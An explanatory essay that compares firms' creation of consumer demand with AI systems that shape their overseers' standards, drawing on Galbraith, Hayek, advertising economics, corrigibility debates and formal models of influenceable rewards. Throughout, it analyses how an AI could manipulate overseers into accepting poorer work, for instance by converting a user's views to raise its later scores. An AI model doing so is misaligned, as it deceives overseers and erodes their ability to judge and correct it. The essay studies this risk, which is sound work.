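# Where the comparison between firms that create demand and AI that shapes its overseers breaks down

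## From firms that create wants to AI that shapes its overseers

Demand creation is a seller's effort, most familiarly through advertising, to change what buyers want rather than meet wants they already have. Economists have disagreed since at least the 1950s about how much demand large firms create, and about whether satisfying wants counts in an economy's favor if the economy created them.

Artificial intelligence raises a similar question. Developers train a modern AI system partly by having people, or automated graders that imitate people, score its outputs, and then adjusting the system to produce more of what scored well. An overseer is a person, group or grading system whose judgment decides how developers train, correct or deploy an AI. A system can win an overseer's approval by doing good work, but it can also do so through overseer shaping, which means changing the overseer's beliefs,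 standards or preferences until the overseer accepts poorer work. This differs from exploiting an overseer, which means winning approval through weaknesses the overseer already has. Suppose an AI writes research summaries for a busy manager who already trusts confident prose. The AI exploits the manager if it wins approval by sounding confident. If the manager no longer thinks to ask for sources after a year of smooth summaries without them, the AI has shaped the manager's standards.

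Firms have long had a motive to change the people who judge them, and people have lived with the results. How good a precedent this is for AI depends on whether the differences between the two cases matter.

### Galbraith's dependence effect

The classic statement about firms is *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of John Kenneth Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958). Galbraith, an American economist, attacked a common defense of economic growth, the claim that more production is always urgent because people's wants stay urgent however much they already own.

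He replied that there may be a good case for satisfying a want even if its origin is frivolous or immoral, but not if the process of satisfying wants also creates them. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, or orange squash. Anyone would applaud the man's search for goods to quiet the demons, unless he had cultivated them himself and his efforts only stirred them up further. In that case, he might wonder whether to keep looking for goods or get rid of some of the demons.

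Galbraith described two ways production creates wants. It does so passively when people see what their neighbors have and want it too, and actively through advertising and salesmanship. He called this dependence of wants on the process that satisfies them the "dependence effect."

Galbraith's evidence that firms actively create wants was mostly how much they spent on advertising. A later edition put the total at about $110 billion in 1987, and he thought such sums too large for a theory of demand to ignore. The spending shows that firms expect advertising to pay, but not that it creates new wants, since a campaign can also inform people or draw them from one brand to another. Galbraith conceded that not all of the spending went on creating wants. He also held that persuasion works only on people far enough from physical need that they do not already know what they want, since a hungry man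 does not need to be told about food. Friedrich Hayek's reply, quoted in Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, was that a want can matter a great deal without being innate, as the whole of human culture shows.

Galbraith concluded only that economists could no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one, since they might be equally well off at either. Once a provider has helped create a want, people's satisfaction is no longer good evidence that the provider has served them well.

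He later proposed a mechanism for the effect, the "revised sequence," in *The New Industrial State* (1967). His son James Galbraith recounts it in *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*, an essay in The Nation. In the usual account, firms respond to consumers' preferences. In the revised sequence, a large firm chooses what it likes from what its engineers can build, then has its advertising and consumer-finance staff make sure the product sells.

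Neither version includes the claim that firms pick out the wants that are cheapest to satisfy. The argument about AI depends on that further step, which needs support from outside Galbraith's work.

### The inference, step by step

The argument from firms runs as follows.

1. A supplier earns more when the buyer is more satisfied.
2. The buyer's satisfaction depends on the product and also on the want that the product has to meet.
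3. The supplier can work on either, at a cost.
4. For some products and some buyers, changing the want yields a given amount of satisfaction more cheaply than improving the product does.
5. In those cases, a supplier in search of the cheapest satisfaction will change the want.

Let *s*(*q*, *w*) be the buyer's satisfaction, where *q* is the quality of the product and *w* is the buyer's want. Spending one more dollar on either quality or persuasion raises *s*, and the supplier gains most by spending it where *s* rises more. A firm that tries many campaigns and repeats the ones that sell will end up spending this way, even without malice or a plan.

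How often persuasion is the cheaper route is an empirical question. Earnings are less closely tied to satisfaction than the list suggests. A firm earns money from sales, and a buyer who is never quite satisfied may keep buying, so a firm often does best by raising wants. The demons in Galbraith's story grow when they are fed, and he cited John Maynard Keynes's remark that the wish to keep ahead of others may be insatiable.

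In the AI case, the supplier is a correction-seeking agent, meaning an AI disposed to find out what its overseers want and to let them correct it. Its behavior corresponds to the product, the overseer's standard for good behavior to the want, and approval, or an absence of corrections, to payment. By the same reasoning, the agent gains whenever changing the standard is easier than meeting it. But advertisers gain by making people want more, while an AI that scores well on approval usually gains from an overseer who asks for little. Airlines that have accustomed passengers to less legroom are closer to the AI case than most advertisers are. Rising wants are visible in sales figures and household debts, whereas falling standards lead to fewer complaints, as real improvement also does.

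### Correction-seeking agents and the basin of attraction

*Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that autonomous AIs with broad goals will have incentives to influence human decisions. That is unsurprising, but the argument from firms is more troubling because it also applies to systems whose designers were trying to make them safe.

Researchers proposed correction-seeking agents to solve a different problem. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, explains in its plain-language summary that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist changes, since the AI will struggle to achieve that goal once people shut it down. The usual word for an AI without that resistance is "corrigible." Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the word broadly in his influential essay *Corrigibility* (2017). His corrigible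 agent helps its overseers work out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed, clarify their own preferences and remain in control of their resources.

Christiano's central claim is that a corrigible agent need not start out perfect. Suppose an AI has learned a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences and is now helping to build its successor. An ordinary agent wants the successor to share its own preferences, so it passes the distortion on. A corrigible agent wants the successor to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it knows the overseer would want that understanding improved, so errors shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that systems from a wide range of starting points settle into the same end state. He likened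 a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

He also had an answer to the worry about manipulation. One agent he had in mind chooses an action by predicting how the overseer would answer if asked how happy they would be with it. If the action works by misleading the overseer, even a fairly crude model of people is enough to predict that the overseer would object. He expected such predictions to improve as systems become more capable.

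Under this approach, the analogy breaks down over when the judging happens. Buyers pay an advertiser after its campaign has influenced them. Christiano's agent is judged by the standards the overseer holds before it acts, so it gains nothing on that action by changing them. The protection is weaker over a long series of actions, because the overseer judging later actions has experienced the results of earlier ones. It also depends on how developers collect ratings, since an answer may already have influenced an overseer who reads it before rating it. Christiano set aside the problem that a learned predictor may fail outside the conditions of its training, though he thought training on deliberately difficult cases was the most plausible remedy.

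In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai pointed out that the overseer and the AI form a system whose working values may be distorted. Overseers may have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, and many powerful people prefer advisers who agree with them. People may also not know how to handle messages that an AI has optimized to persuade them. A correction-seeking agent can track such an overseer more and more closely without bringing either of them closer to sound values. Christiano's conclusion therefore requires a second basin of attraction, around the overseer's true values, that draws both the human and the AI back when they have strayed. Dai left open whether this basin exists, but added that if it does, other approaches to alignment would tolerate error equally well, and correction-seeking would lose much of its special appeal.

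A commenter on Dai's post raised a slower version of the problem, in which each change looks sensible to the people of the time but the series ends somewhere their predecessors would rightly have rejected. The AI need not deceive anyone for this to happen, and Christiano's agent would have no objection to predict at any step.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a later critique, focuses on detection. It compares AI developers to engineers who must build a cargo ship for the open ocean but can test it only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find there and still know little about how the ship will handle a storm after ten years of wear. Correction likewise stops once people have removed the errors they can see. The critique puts failure at close to certain, but that estimate rests on its writer's own attempt to imagine hidden flaws, a method the critique grants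 can overstate the danger. The point about detection doesn't depend on the estimate, and it applies especially to overseer shaping, which impairs the overseers who have to detect it.

### How to test the analogy

In an argument from analogy, we infer that because a less familiar case shares some features with a familiar one, it shares a further feature too. Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a comic example. "Has the same color as," said of swans, has the same logical form as "is congruent with," said of line segments. Swans of one color often gather in groups, but nobody should expect congruent line segments to do the same.

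The entry describes a better test, from the philosopher Paul Bartha. We work out what connects the shared features to the conclusion in the familiar case, then check whether the other case lacks anything that connection depends on. Only such a gap is a critical disanalogy. British judges have reasoned in a similar way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, where the consumer had no chance to examine the contents beforehand. The principle did not carry over to a workman injured by a defective crane. Cranes differ from bottles in many ways, but the difference that mattered was that he could examine the crane and knew about its defects.

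A difference between the two cases can also strengthen the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Ancient Mars was probably warmer than Mars is now. That makes it less like Antarctica but a better candidate for life, because cold makes survival harder.

Competition, slow learning, the threat of lawsuits and exit (a buyer's power to switch suppliers or stop buying) may limit firms' ability to create wants. If firms create wants despite these limits, an AI that faces weaker ones can shape its overseers more freely, and the corporate record understates the risk. The record overstates the risk if demand creation depends on something that firms have and AI systems lack, such as income that grows with every extra sale.

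"The risk" also needs taking apart, since it runs together three questions:

- Does the incentive to change the judge exist at all?
- How strong is it, compared with the incentive to do better work?
- Can people notice the damage and undo it?

A mathematical model can establish that an incentive exists without showing how strong it is. Measurements of advertising provide evidence about strength, at least for firms. Customers' ability to leave limits how far a shop can push them and gives them a way to recover. The incentive remains, because even a shop with ten rivals gains when a customer comes to want what it stocks. Two systems with identical incentives may also learn at very different speeds, and people have less time to catch the faster one.

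### Two readings of the corporate record

The economist Robin Hanson took the reassuring view in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He expected the arrival of AI to look like "lawful capitalism," with many organizations supplying many AIs, and law and competition pushing each organization to give customers more of what they want. Suppliers would test their systems closely, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause. When a system's values turned out wrong, its makers and customers would suffer most of the harm, so both would have reason to look for trouble early. Where outsiders might suffer more, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

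He was blunter about persuasion, saying that teams of advertisers and video-game designers have outmatched the individual mind for decades. Listening to many competing persuaders, and trusting other teams to tell them whom to believe, is what saves people, "if anything does." He saw no reason why that could not continue with AI. He also allowed that an AI doing work its owners cannot easily follow may start to serve itself, as managers do when shareholders are far away. Economists call what such managers take "agency rents." But he found no support in the economics literature for the fear that these rents grow with the intelligence gap between agent and owner.

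AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the researcher Katja Grace, takes the standard argument that AI will bring catastrophe and replaces "AI" with "corporation." Most of the steps still apply, yet few people expect corporations to destroy humanity. Perhaps firms are safer because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or coherent enough. In that case, Grace argues, the argument about AI has to include those differences explicitly. This demand is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who finds the example of firms reassuring about AI.

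Hanson's case is weakest where customers cannot tell that anything has gone wrong. He admitted that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways they cannot see, but he called such cases rare and gave no figures. An AI that shapes its overseers would be such a case, because a manager who has stopped asking it for sources is satisfied and sees nothing wrong.

Some writers on AI alignment take the opposing view that firms are too weak and too constrained to serve as a guide. A firm's decisions are limited by how fast its people can think. It can hire the best strategist available, but it cannot act on a plan that its executives fail to recognize as good. Its members have conflicting aims, and an executive may pass up profit for fear of being taken to court personally. Galbraith's own picture supports this. In his son's account in The Nation, committees run the large corporation,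 and whose interests it serves depends on who takes part in them. Each firm is also surrounded by other firms of its size, governments and the public, all of which move at human speed. An advanced AI might run far faster, improve its own methods of thinking and work through copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. If firms have stayed tolerable because they are slow, divided and surrounded by equals, their record gives little reassurance about a system that is none of these things.

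This reading is strongest for AI far beyond human ability, the case its proponents mostly have in mind. Some of the old restraints still apply to a system nearer the human level, working inside a company that can retrain it. The reading also doesn't show that an AI *will* shape its overseers. It removes one reason not to worry, but other evidence would have to show that the AI has an incentive to do so.

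Hanson relies on persuaders competing with one another, and much of the disagreement is about whether they will. A commenter on his *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* objected that rival AI factions may never form, because the systems may all be copies of one base model or products of similar training. A user who consults ten such related advisers may hear the same opinion from all of them. Researchers can measure how alike rival models are in practice.

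## Economic theory: many competing sellers and a single one

### Hayek's reply to Galbraith

Economists debated whether rival persuaders keep one another in check long before anyone asked the question about AI. Hayek argued that they do in his 1961 reply to Galbraith, a short essay that the Mises Institute reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He thought that only food, shelter and sex were probably innate wants, and he used the arts to show how much learned wants can matter. Nobody wanted novels before novelists wrote them, and Hayek learned his taste for Jane Austen from others, yet it would be absurd to conclude that literature is worth little. Similarly, schools try to give children a taste for poetry, and that taste has value even though teachers produced it.

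The same holds for overseers. A programmer who has worked beside a good AI assistant for a year may come to care about security flaws she used to overlook. In that case, the assistant has improved her standards. The origin of a standard does not determine whether it is good, so the worry about AI has to be that overseers' standards will fall until they accept poorer work.

Hayek also denied that producers control what people want. Every producer tries to, he wrote, but each one's success depends partly on what the others do. Their "joint but uncoordinated efforts" are only one of many influences on tastes, and each buyer can still choose among all their offers. Even a buyer under pressure from a single producer would soon learn from the "much more powerful example of his fellows."

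Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, but he thought this does not happen in markets. A single AI with a handful of overseers looks closer to the case he ruled out, because it has no rivals influencing those overseers in other directions.

Even an overseer with only one AI can still learn from colleagues, memories of how people used to do the work, and results that come in later whether or not the AI reported them. The AI approaches Hayek's exception only as it takes over these sources, for instance by writing the summaries, picking the examples that the overseer sees and drafting the checklist for judging them. Even then, control need not do harm. A schoolteacher whose pupils have to attend comes about as close as anyone to determining tastes, and Hayek approved of the result. But teachers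 do not earn more when their pupils learn to accept worse poems, whereas an AI may be rewarded more when its overseer learns to accept worse work.

Hayek's argument has a gap, because uncoordinated efforts need not cancel out. Ten breweries each promote their own beer, but all of them present beer-drinking as pleasant. No single brewery determines anyone's tastes, but together they push people toward drinking beer. Rival AI systems that all seek users' approval could likewise make users a little more credulous without coordinating. How hard sellers push in a shared direction depends on who bears the cost and who gains.

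### Who pays to promote a whole category

Suppose a campaign to make buyers like a whole category of product, such as milk, would cost 30 and earn the sellers 100 in total. If ten equal sellers share the market, any one that paid for the campaign would spend 30 to earn 10, so each declines and hopes another will pay. Economists call this free riding. A monopolist would earn the full 100, so it runs the campaign. In general, a seller with a fraction *s* of the market profits by paying alone if 100*s* is more than 30. With three equal sellers, each would earn about 33, slightly more than the campaign costs, while with four, each would earn 25 and none would pay alone. Even with three sellers, the campaign may not happen, because each would rather one of the other two paid.

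Ten sellers could split the cost, paying 3 each to gain 10. But a seller that refuses while the other nine cover the cost gains 10 and pays nothing. American farm law addresses this by requiring beef and dairy producers, among others, to pay a levy that funds advertising for the product as a whole. One farm's milk is much like another's, so a dairy farmer who alone paid to advertise milk would mostly help the neighbors. The compulsory levies suggest that free riding is a real obstacle. They are weaker evidence that the campaigns work, because a well-organized majority can also make a reluctant minority pay for advertising that does little.

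Bradley Shapiro (2018), in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, tested for free riding among makers of antidepressants. A television commercial for an antidepressant spends most of its time on the illness, and the doctor chooses the prescription, so the commercial often helps a competitor. Shapiro found that firms advertised less, and less often, where their rivals advertised heavily. He then simulated a cooperative that set every firm's budget for the good of the industry. It would advertise four times as much as competing firms do and enlarge the market by 18 percent. He treated these figures as an upper bound because the comparison assumes that competing firms free ride as much as is profitable. Fierce Pharma's *Do rival DTC campaigns help your own brand?* reports that he compared the idea to the dairy industry's "Got Milk?" campaign. More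 advertising would not necessarily hurt patients, since many doctors think depression is undertreated.

De Beers, the diamond company, is a rare example of a seller large enough to promote a category by itself. *De Beers and Beyond* (Kretschmer, 1998), a London Business School case study, reports that the company's selling arm once handled more than 80 percent of the world's diamonds and still handled 65 to 75 percent in the late 1990s. About half of the supply came from De Beers's own mines. It bought the rest from other producers and charged them a handling and marketing fee of 10 to 20 percent, much like a private levy. When Zaire left to escape the fee, De Beers sold stones from its stockpile at low prices until Zaire's revenue collapsed, then readmitted it on worse terms.

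With that position, De Beers could afford to advertise diamonds in general. After the stock market crash of 1987, it looked for new buyers in Japan and among men. Rubel & Ménasché's *The industry needs a change of pace in diamond advertising*, from a diamond trader's website, recounts that De Beers paid for such campaigns whenever diamonds lagged behind other luxuries, and in 2002 committed $200 million a year to them. Then new competitors appeared, and De Beers moved the money to its own brands.

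The theory predicts this retreat, although a seller with 65 percent of the market would still pay for the campaign in the example above. A smaller share mainly reduces how much is worth spending, because each further dollar of advertising usually brings in less than the one before, and a seller that keeps less of the gain stops sooner. De Beers had another reason to build a brand. In *Art & Commerce*, an Adweek column, Goldman describes the company's new "forever mark" as a guarantee to uneasy customers that its diamonds had not financed wars.

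For AI, the counterpart of a category campaign is anything that makes overseers more lenient toward AI work in general, such as a habit of not asking for sources. If ten unrelated systems each do a tenth of the work, a system that gives up some approval today to spread that habit gets only a tenth of the benefit, whereas a single system doing all the work would get all of it. Dividing the work therefore discourages only influence that requires a system to give something up. Confident prose requires no sacrifice and wins approval at once, so all ten systems will use it, and their users will stop asking for sources as a by-product.

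### Advertising that takes customers from rivals

A brewer wants people to drink more beer and also wants to win other brewers' customers, who are more numerous when there are more brewers. In *Advertising and Market Structure*, Schmalensee (1982) combined both motives in one model, in which *N* identical firms sell at a fixed price and each firm's sales equal the size of the market times its share.

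Let *a* be the percentage by which the market grows when all firms advertise 1 percent more, and let *e* measure how strongly shares respond to differences in advertising. If one firm advertises 1 percent more, the market grows by *a*/*N* percent, because that firm accounts for only part of the total. Its share grows by *e*(1 − 1/*N*) percent, because a firm with a small share has more customers left to take. The firm keeps adding advertising until the last dollar earns back exactly a dollar. At that point

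advertising ÷ gross profit = *a*/*N* + *e*(1 − 1/*N*),

where gross profit means profit before the cost of advertising. With one seller only *a* matters, and with very many only *e* does. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Number of sellers | Advertising mostly moves customers between sellers (*a* = 0.05, *e* = 0.40) | Advertising mostly enlarges the market (*a* = 0.40, *e* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
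| 1 | 5% of gross profit | 40% of gross profit |
| 2 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 31.3% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 36.5% | 8.5% |

Adding sellers can therefore raise or lower the amount of persuasion. In the left-hand column, competition raises spending about sevenfold, and much of it is wasted, since identical firms that advertise equally keep the shares they started with. If *e* is above 1, the contest becomes so expensive that a large enough group of firms earns no profit. In the right-hand column, competition cuts spending by nearly four-fifths.

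### Whether people gain from changed tastes

These calculations show how much influence sellers will pay for, but not whether it does harm. Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman addressed that question in *Advertising and Welfare*, which they circulated in 1976 and published in 1978. They assumed that advertising changes tastes, and compared the seller's gain with society's gain, which included the seller's profit.

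A small example shows their reasoning. A monopolist sells 100 units at $10 each, and each costs $5 to make. A campaign costing $110 changes tastes enough for the firm to sell 102 units at $11. Gross profit rises from $500 to $612, which is $2 more than the campaign cost. But $100 of the increase comes from charging a dollar more for the 100 units people were already buying, which only moves money from buyers to the firm. Society spends $110 on advertising and gains two extra units, which cost $10 to make and are worth about $20 by the buyers' old tastes. By the new tastes, the two units are worth about $2 more. The first 100 still add nothing, because by the new tastes they were just as valuable before the campaign.

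Dixit and Norman concluded that firms do too much advertising of this kind, whichever tastes we use as the standard. They found the case stronger with a few large competitors than with a monopolist, and strongest with many small ones.

In AI, the extra dollar on the first 100 units corresponds to the extra approval a system wins for the same work when its overseer's standard falls. A system that writes a thousand reports a week for one manager gains on all thousand. If ten systems split those reports equally, each gains on a hundred.

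Critics disputed how Dixit and Norman measured the benefit. Carl Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, pointed out that their argument fails when there is more than one consumer. They assume that the right people, judged by the new tastes, were already buying the product, so they leave out the gain when advertising brings in people who will value it more. Schmalensee thought the verdict on advertising was partly circular, because it depends on which tastes count as people's true ones, and economics alone cannot settle that. Persuasion leads people to buy too much if their true tastes are the ones they had before any advertising, but a monopolist advertises too little if their true tastes are the ones they would have after unlimited advertising.

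Someone judging an AI's influence has to make the same choice, but can often check facts too. A summary without sources is worse by the manager's old standard and fine by the new one, but whether its claims are true doesn't depend on either standard. There is no comparable fact to check when deciding whether a new liking for silk shirts is a mistake.

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoided the choice by assuming that underlying tastes never change. They treated advertisements as what Murphy calls, in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, "complementary goods that you buy along with the product," as people might buy butter with bread. If advertising makes someone feel like a basketball star in a pair of shoes, the shoes are worth more to that person, who pays partly for the feeling. On this theory there can be too little advertising as well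 as too much. A monopolist can't charge each buyer for all the pleasure an enjoyable advertisement adds, so it may advertise too little.

Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, used the theory to argue against its reassuring interpretation. An advertisement can also raise demand by making people discontented with what they own or by making competing products seem worse. Under Becker and Murphy's theory, people will pay for advertising they like, but firms have to pay or force them to sit through advertising they dislike. By this test, people dislike most advertising, since most viewers put up with television commercials only to see the programs.

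The test is less useful for overseers. Many people would pay for an assistant that agrees with them, so its flattery would count as a good. But an overseer's job is to judge well, and influence they enjoy can make their judgment worse.

### Why rivals may not expose hidden charges

Competition is also supposed to protect buyers by giving each firm a reason to point out its rivals' tricks. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) showed how this can fail even when there are many competitors and advertising is free.

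In their example, a room costs the Hilton hotel chain $100 to supply. Guests do not think about extras such as parking and telephone calls when they book, but later spend $20 on them. These extras cost Hilton nothing, so competition pushes its advertised price down to $80. A rival chain, Transparent, charges $100 with free extras and considers warning Hilton's guests. Suppose a guest who hears the warning can avoid the extras at an inconvenience worth $10, perhaps by taking a taxi instead of parking. She can stay at Hilton for the equivalent of $90, so she has no reason to switch. The warning would cost Hilton money but win Transparent no customers, so Transparent keeps quiet. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing."

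They were explaining why sellers hide some prices. Over the life of a home printer, the ink can cost ten times as much as the printer itself, yet they cite a finding that only 3 percent of owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. If all customers were fully rational, hiding the price would backfire, because they would assume that a hidden price was high.

Hiding charges is like exploiting a judge rather than creating demand, because guests overlooked parking before Hilton did anything. The number of sellers has little effect on whether firms hide charges, but it does affect who keeps the money. Competition made Hilton return the $20 to guests through a lower room price, while a monopolist could have kept it.

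This weakens Hanson's hope that rival teams will tell people whom to believe, because a team will do so only if it profits from the warning. Whether an AI supplier profits depends on what users do once they are warned. A user who learns that her assistant flatters her can ignore the compliments and keep an otherwise good product, so the rival that warned her gains nothing. But if she learns that it invents sources, she has a reason to leave, and a rival has a reason to tell her. The curse in the hotel example also depends on the extras being easy to avoid. If avoiding them cost a guest more than $20, she would pay $100 at either hotel, and Hilton's discount would no longer give her a reason to stay there.

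### What exit and diverse tastes can do

Exit limits any seller in a simple way. Let *v* be what a product seems to be worth to a buyer, *p* its price, *u* the net value that the best alternative seems to offer, and *k* the cost of switching. The buyer stays as long as

*v* − *p* ≥ *u* − *k*.

A customer leaves if a seller's offer becomes worth less to her than her best alternative, whose value is *u*. This limits how far the seller can let quality slip, and good rivals tighten the limit by raising *u*.

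Exit protects a buyer only against a product that seems worse to her. If the seller has changed her tastes, *v* stays high while the product declines, and she sees no reason to leave even though she is free to. Changed tastes can also limit competition from resale. De Beers promoted the idea that diamonds are forever, which, as Kretschmer explains, meant that owners should not resell them. Every ring already sold could have competed with new stones, but most owners did not want to sell, though they were free to.

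Switching costs protect a seller even when the buyer's judgment is sound. If the switching cost *k* is 20, the seller can offer 20 less than the best alternative and still keep her. Someone who learns the price of ink after buying a printer, for example, would have to replace the printer to avoid paying it. An organization that has rebuilt its procedures around one AI system may be in a similar position, but its *k* probably grows every year.

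Differences between people help in other ways. A message that persuades one group may not persuade another, and the people it doesn't persuade give rivals someone to sell to and provide the example that Hayek relied on. Differences also help reviewers catch problems. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing that an AI's work has declined. The chance that all of them miss it is about 73 percent with three reviewers and 4 percent with thirty. But if all thirty share the same blind spot, the chance is 90 percent, the same as with one reviewer.

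Switching sellers also fails to protect customers who all share a blind spot. If every customer overlooks the same charge, every hotel can hide it, and a guest who leaves one hotel will face the same charge at the next. A small group of overseers has a further disadvantage, because an AI that works with three people every day could learn what persuades each of them, while a broadcaster has to choose one message for millions.

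### What a single optimizer would supply

An AI without rivals has less reason to win side-by-side comparisons, so it should make less use of influence that moves people from one supplier to another, such as flattering users more than another assistant does or disparaging that assistant's answers. Firms spend heavily on trying to win customers from one another, so evidence from markets overstates how much of this influence a single AI would use. Some would remain, because overseers can always go back to working without AI. De Beers dominated the diamond market but still had to compete with what an old brief from its advertising agency, quoted by Goldman, called "competitive luxuries."

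A single AI system has more reason than one of many competitors to influence its overseers in ways that would also benefit rivals. It might encourage them to tolerate unchecked work in general, or to believe that independent checks aren't worth doing. Few firms have been able to capture all the gains from changing how people judge a whole category of products, so the market record understates this risk. The number of competitors matters less when the influence exploits weaknesses that overseers already have, because competing firms exploit existing weaknesses too.

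All this assumes an optimizer that will give up something now for a gain later. The directors of De Beers could plan over decades, but a training process that scores each answer separately doesn't reward an AI for having made its overseer more lenient last month. An AI trained this way could therefore never learn to lower its overseer's standards, even if it would receive the whole benefit.

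## Formal models: when an AI gains by changing the person who judges it

A training process can reward an AI for lowering its overseer's standards only if the lower standards later raise a score that the process counts. Whether they do depends on whose judgment supplies the score and how far into the future the process counts scores. Researchers have built mathematical models that specify both.

### A judge whose standards can move

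The usual model of an AI acting step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the AI collects a reward. One fixed rule sets the rewards, so the AI cannot change what counts as good work. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process consists of:

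- a set of states of the outside world, *s*
- a set of actions the AI can take, *a*
- a set of "cognitive states" of the person, θ, which cover whatever affects that person's evaluation of the AI, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a transition rule, which gives the chances of each next *s* and next θ, given the current *s*, θ and *a*
- a reward function for each cognitive state, *R*(*s*, *a*; θ).

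The AI's actions can therefore change θ, and the same action may earn a different score afterwards. For the manager who reads research summaries, θ includes how readily they ask for sources.

Once θ can change, someone has to decide which version of the person keeps score. Let *H*, the horizon, be the number of steps over which the AI's rewards count. Two natural choices are

real-time reward = the sum over all *H* steps of *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*; θₜ)

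initial reward = the sum over all *H* steps of *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*; θ₀).

Real-time reward scores each step by the person's judgment at that moment. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period use something close to it, because each click reflects the user's current tastes. Initial reward scores every step by the person's starting judgment, θ₀.

### The conspiracy example

Carroll and colleagues imagine a user named Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the content at −100 in his natural state and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist.

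Suppose that doing nothing scores zero. An AI that shows the content at all *H* steps faces Bob's original judgment once and his changed judgment *H* − 1 times, so its real-time reward is

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

The AI loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two, gains 100 over three and gains 800 over ten. Carroll and colleagues also find that the AI gains from influencing Bob at any horizon above two steps. One of their appendix tables says it gains at every horizon, but with these rewards that is true only if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist.

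If changing someone's judgment lowers an AI's reward by *c* at the first step and raises it by *g* at each later step, the change increases total reward over *H* steps when *g*(*H* − 1) is more than *c*. Carroll and colleagues prove a related theorem for a world with two cognitive states, predictable transitions and no way back to the original state. They show that if the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, influence is the best policy over a long enough horizon, however large the initial loss of reward.

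Bob may not be able to prevent his conversion by scoring the first step lower. A defender of real-time reward might say that the example understates his objection, and that if he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score that step low enough to outweigh everything that follows. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores for the same reason, and each would keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's.

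The arithmetic also provides no way to tell good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues show this with a personal trainer that nudges a tired person into becoming energetic. This case has the same structure as Bob's, but many people would welcome the result. Schmalensee met the same difficulty with advertising, where the verdict depended on which tastes count as a person's true ones.

### Holding the AI to the starting judgment

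Initial reward removes the incentive to convert Bob. His original judgment applies at every step, so showing him the content reduces the reward by 100 each time, and the AI does nothing.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts. The AI keeps showing him the content, and if he drifts back to his earlier views, its best policy is to convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in." Asking Bob for new ratings from time to time may not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same content. Lock-in also blocks improvement. If an AI is scored by last year's standards for computer code, it gains nothing by responding when its reviewers learn to care about security flaws.

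An AI that maximizes initial reward can even push people away from the judgment this objective is meant to respect. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that maximizes reward according to his initial ambition steers him into poetry and keeps him there, even though Derek is now unhappy and scores every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules, each a different notion of what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person, and found flaws in all of them.

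| Rule for scoring the AI | What the AI does to Bob in his natural state | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: each step by the person's judgment at that step | Converts him if *H* is above 2 | Rewards changes that make later approval easier to win |
| Final: every step by the person's judgment at the end | Converts him, even over one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial: every step by the starting judgment | Leaves him alone | Locks in the starting judgment |
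| Natural shifts: by the judgments the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Still steers Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time: real-time reward, provided the person's judgment takes its natural course | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence, such as a tutor's |
| Myopic: only the current step, by current judgment | Leaves him alone | Can reward clickbait, whose costs come later |
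| Privileged: by one judgment that the designers consider correct | Depends on the judgment they choose | Requires designers to know which judgment is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement: only behavior that every version of the person likes at least as well as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

These comparisons assume that designers know exactly how a person's judgment will change, so missing data cannot explain the flaws. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) casts doubt on the starting point as well. It reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. On this view, a developer who records an overseer's initial judgment has already influenced it. The paper proposes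 treating alignment as a problem of control, in which designers regulate how an AI affects the way people's preferences change, but designers would still have to decide which changes are acceptable.

### What a frozen reward model can reward

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method of training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from an early version of the AI. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. They then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

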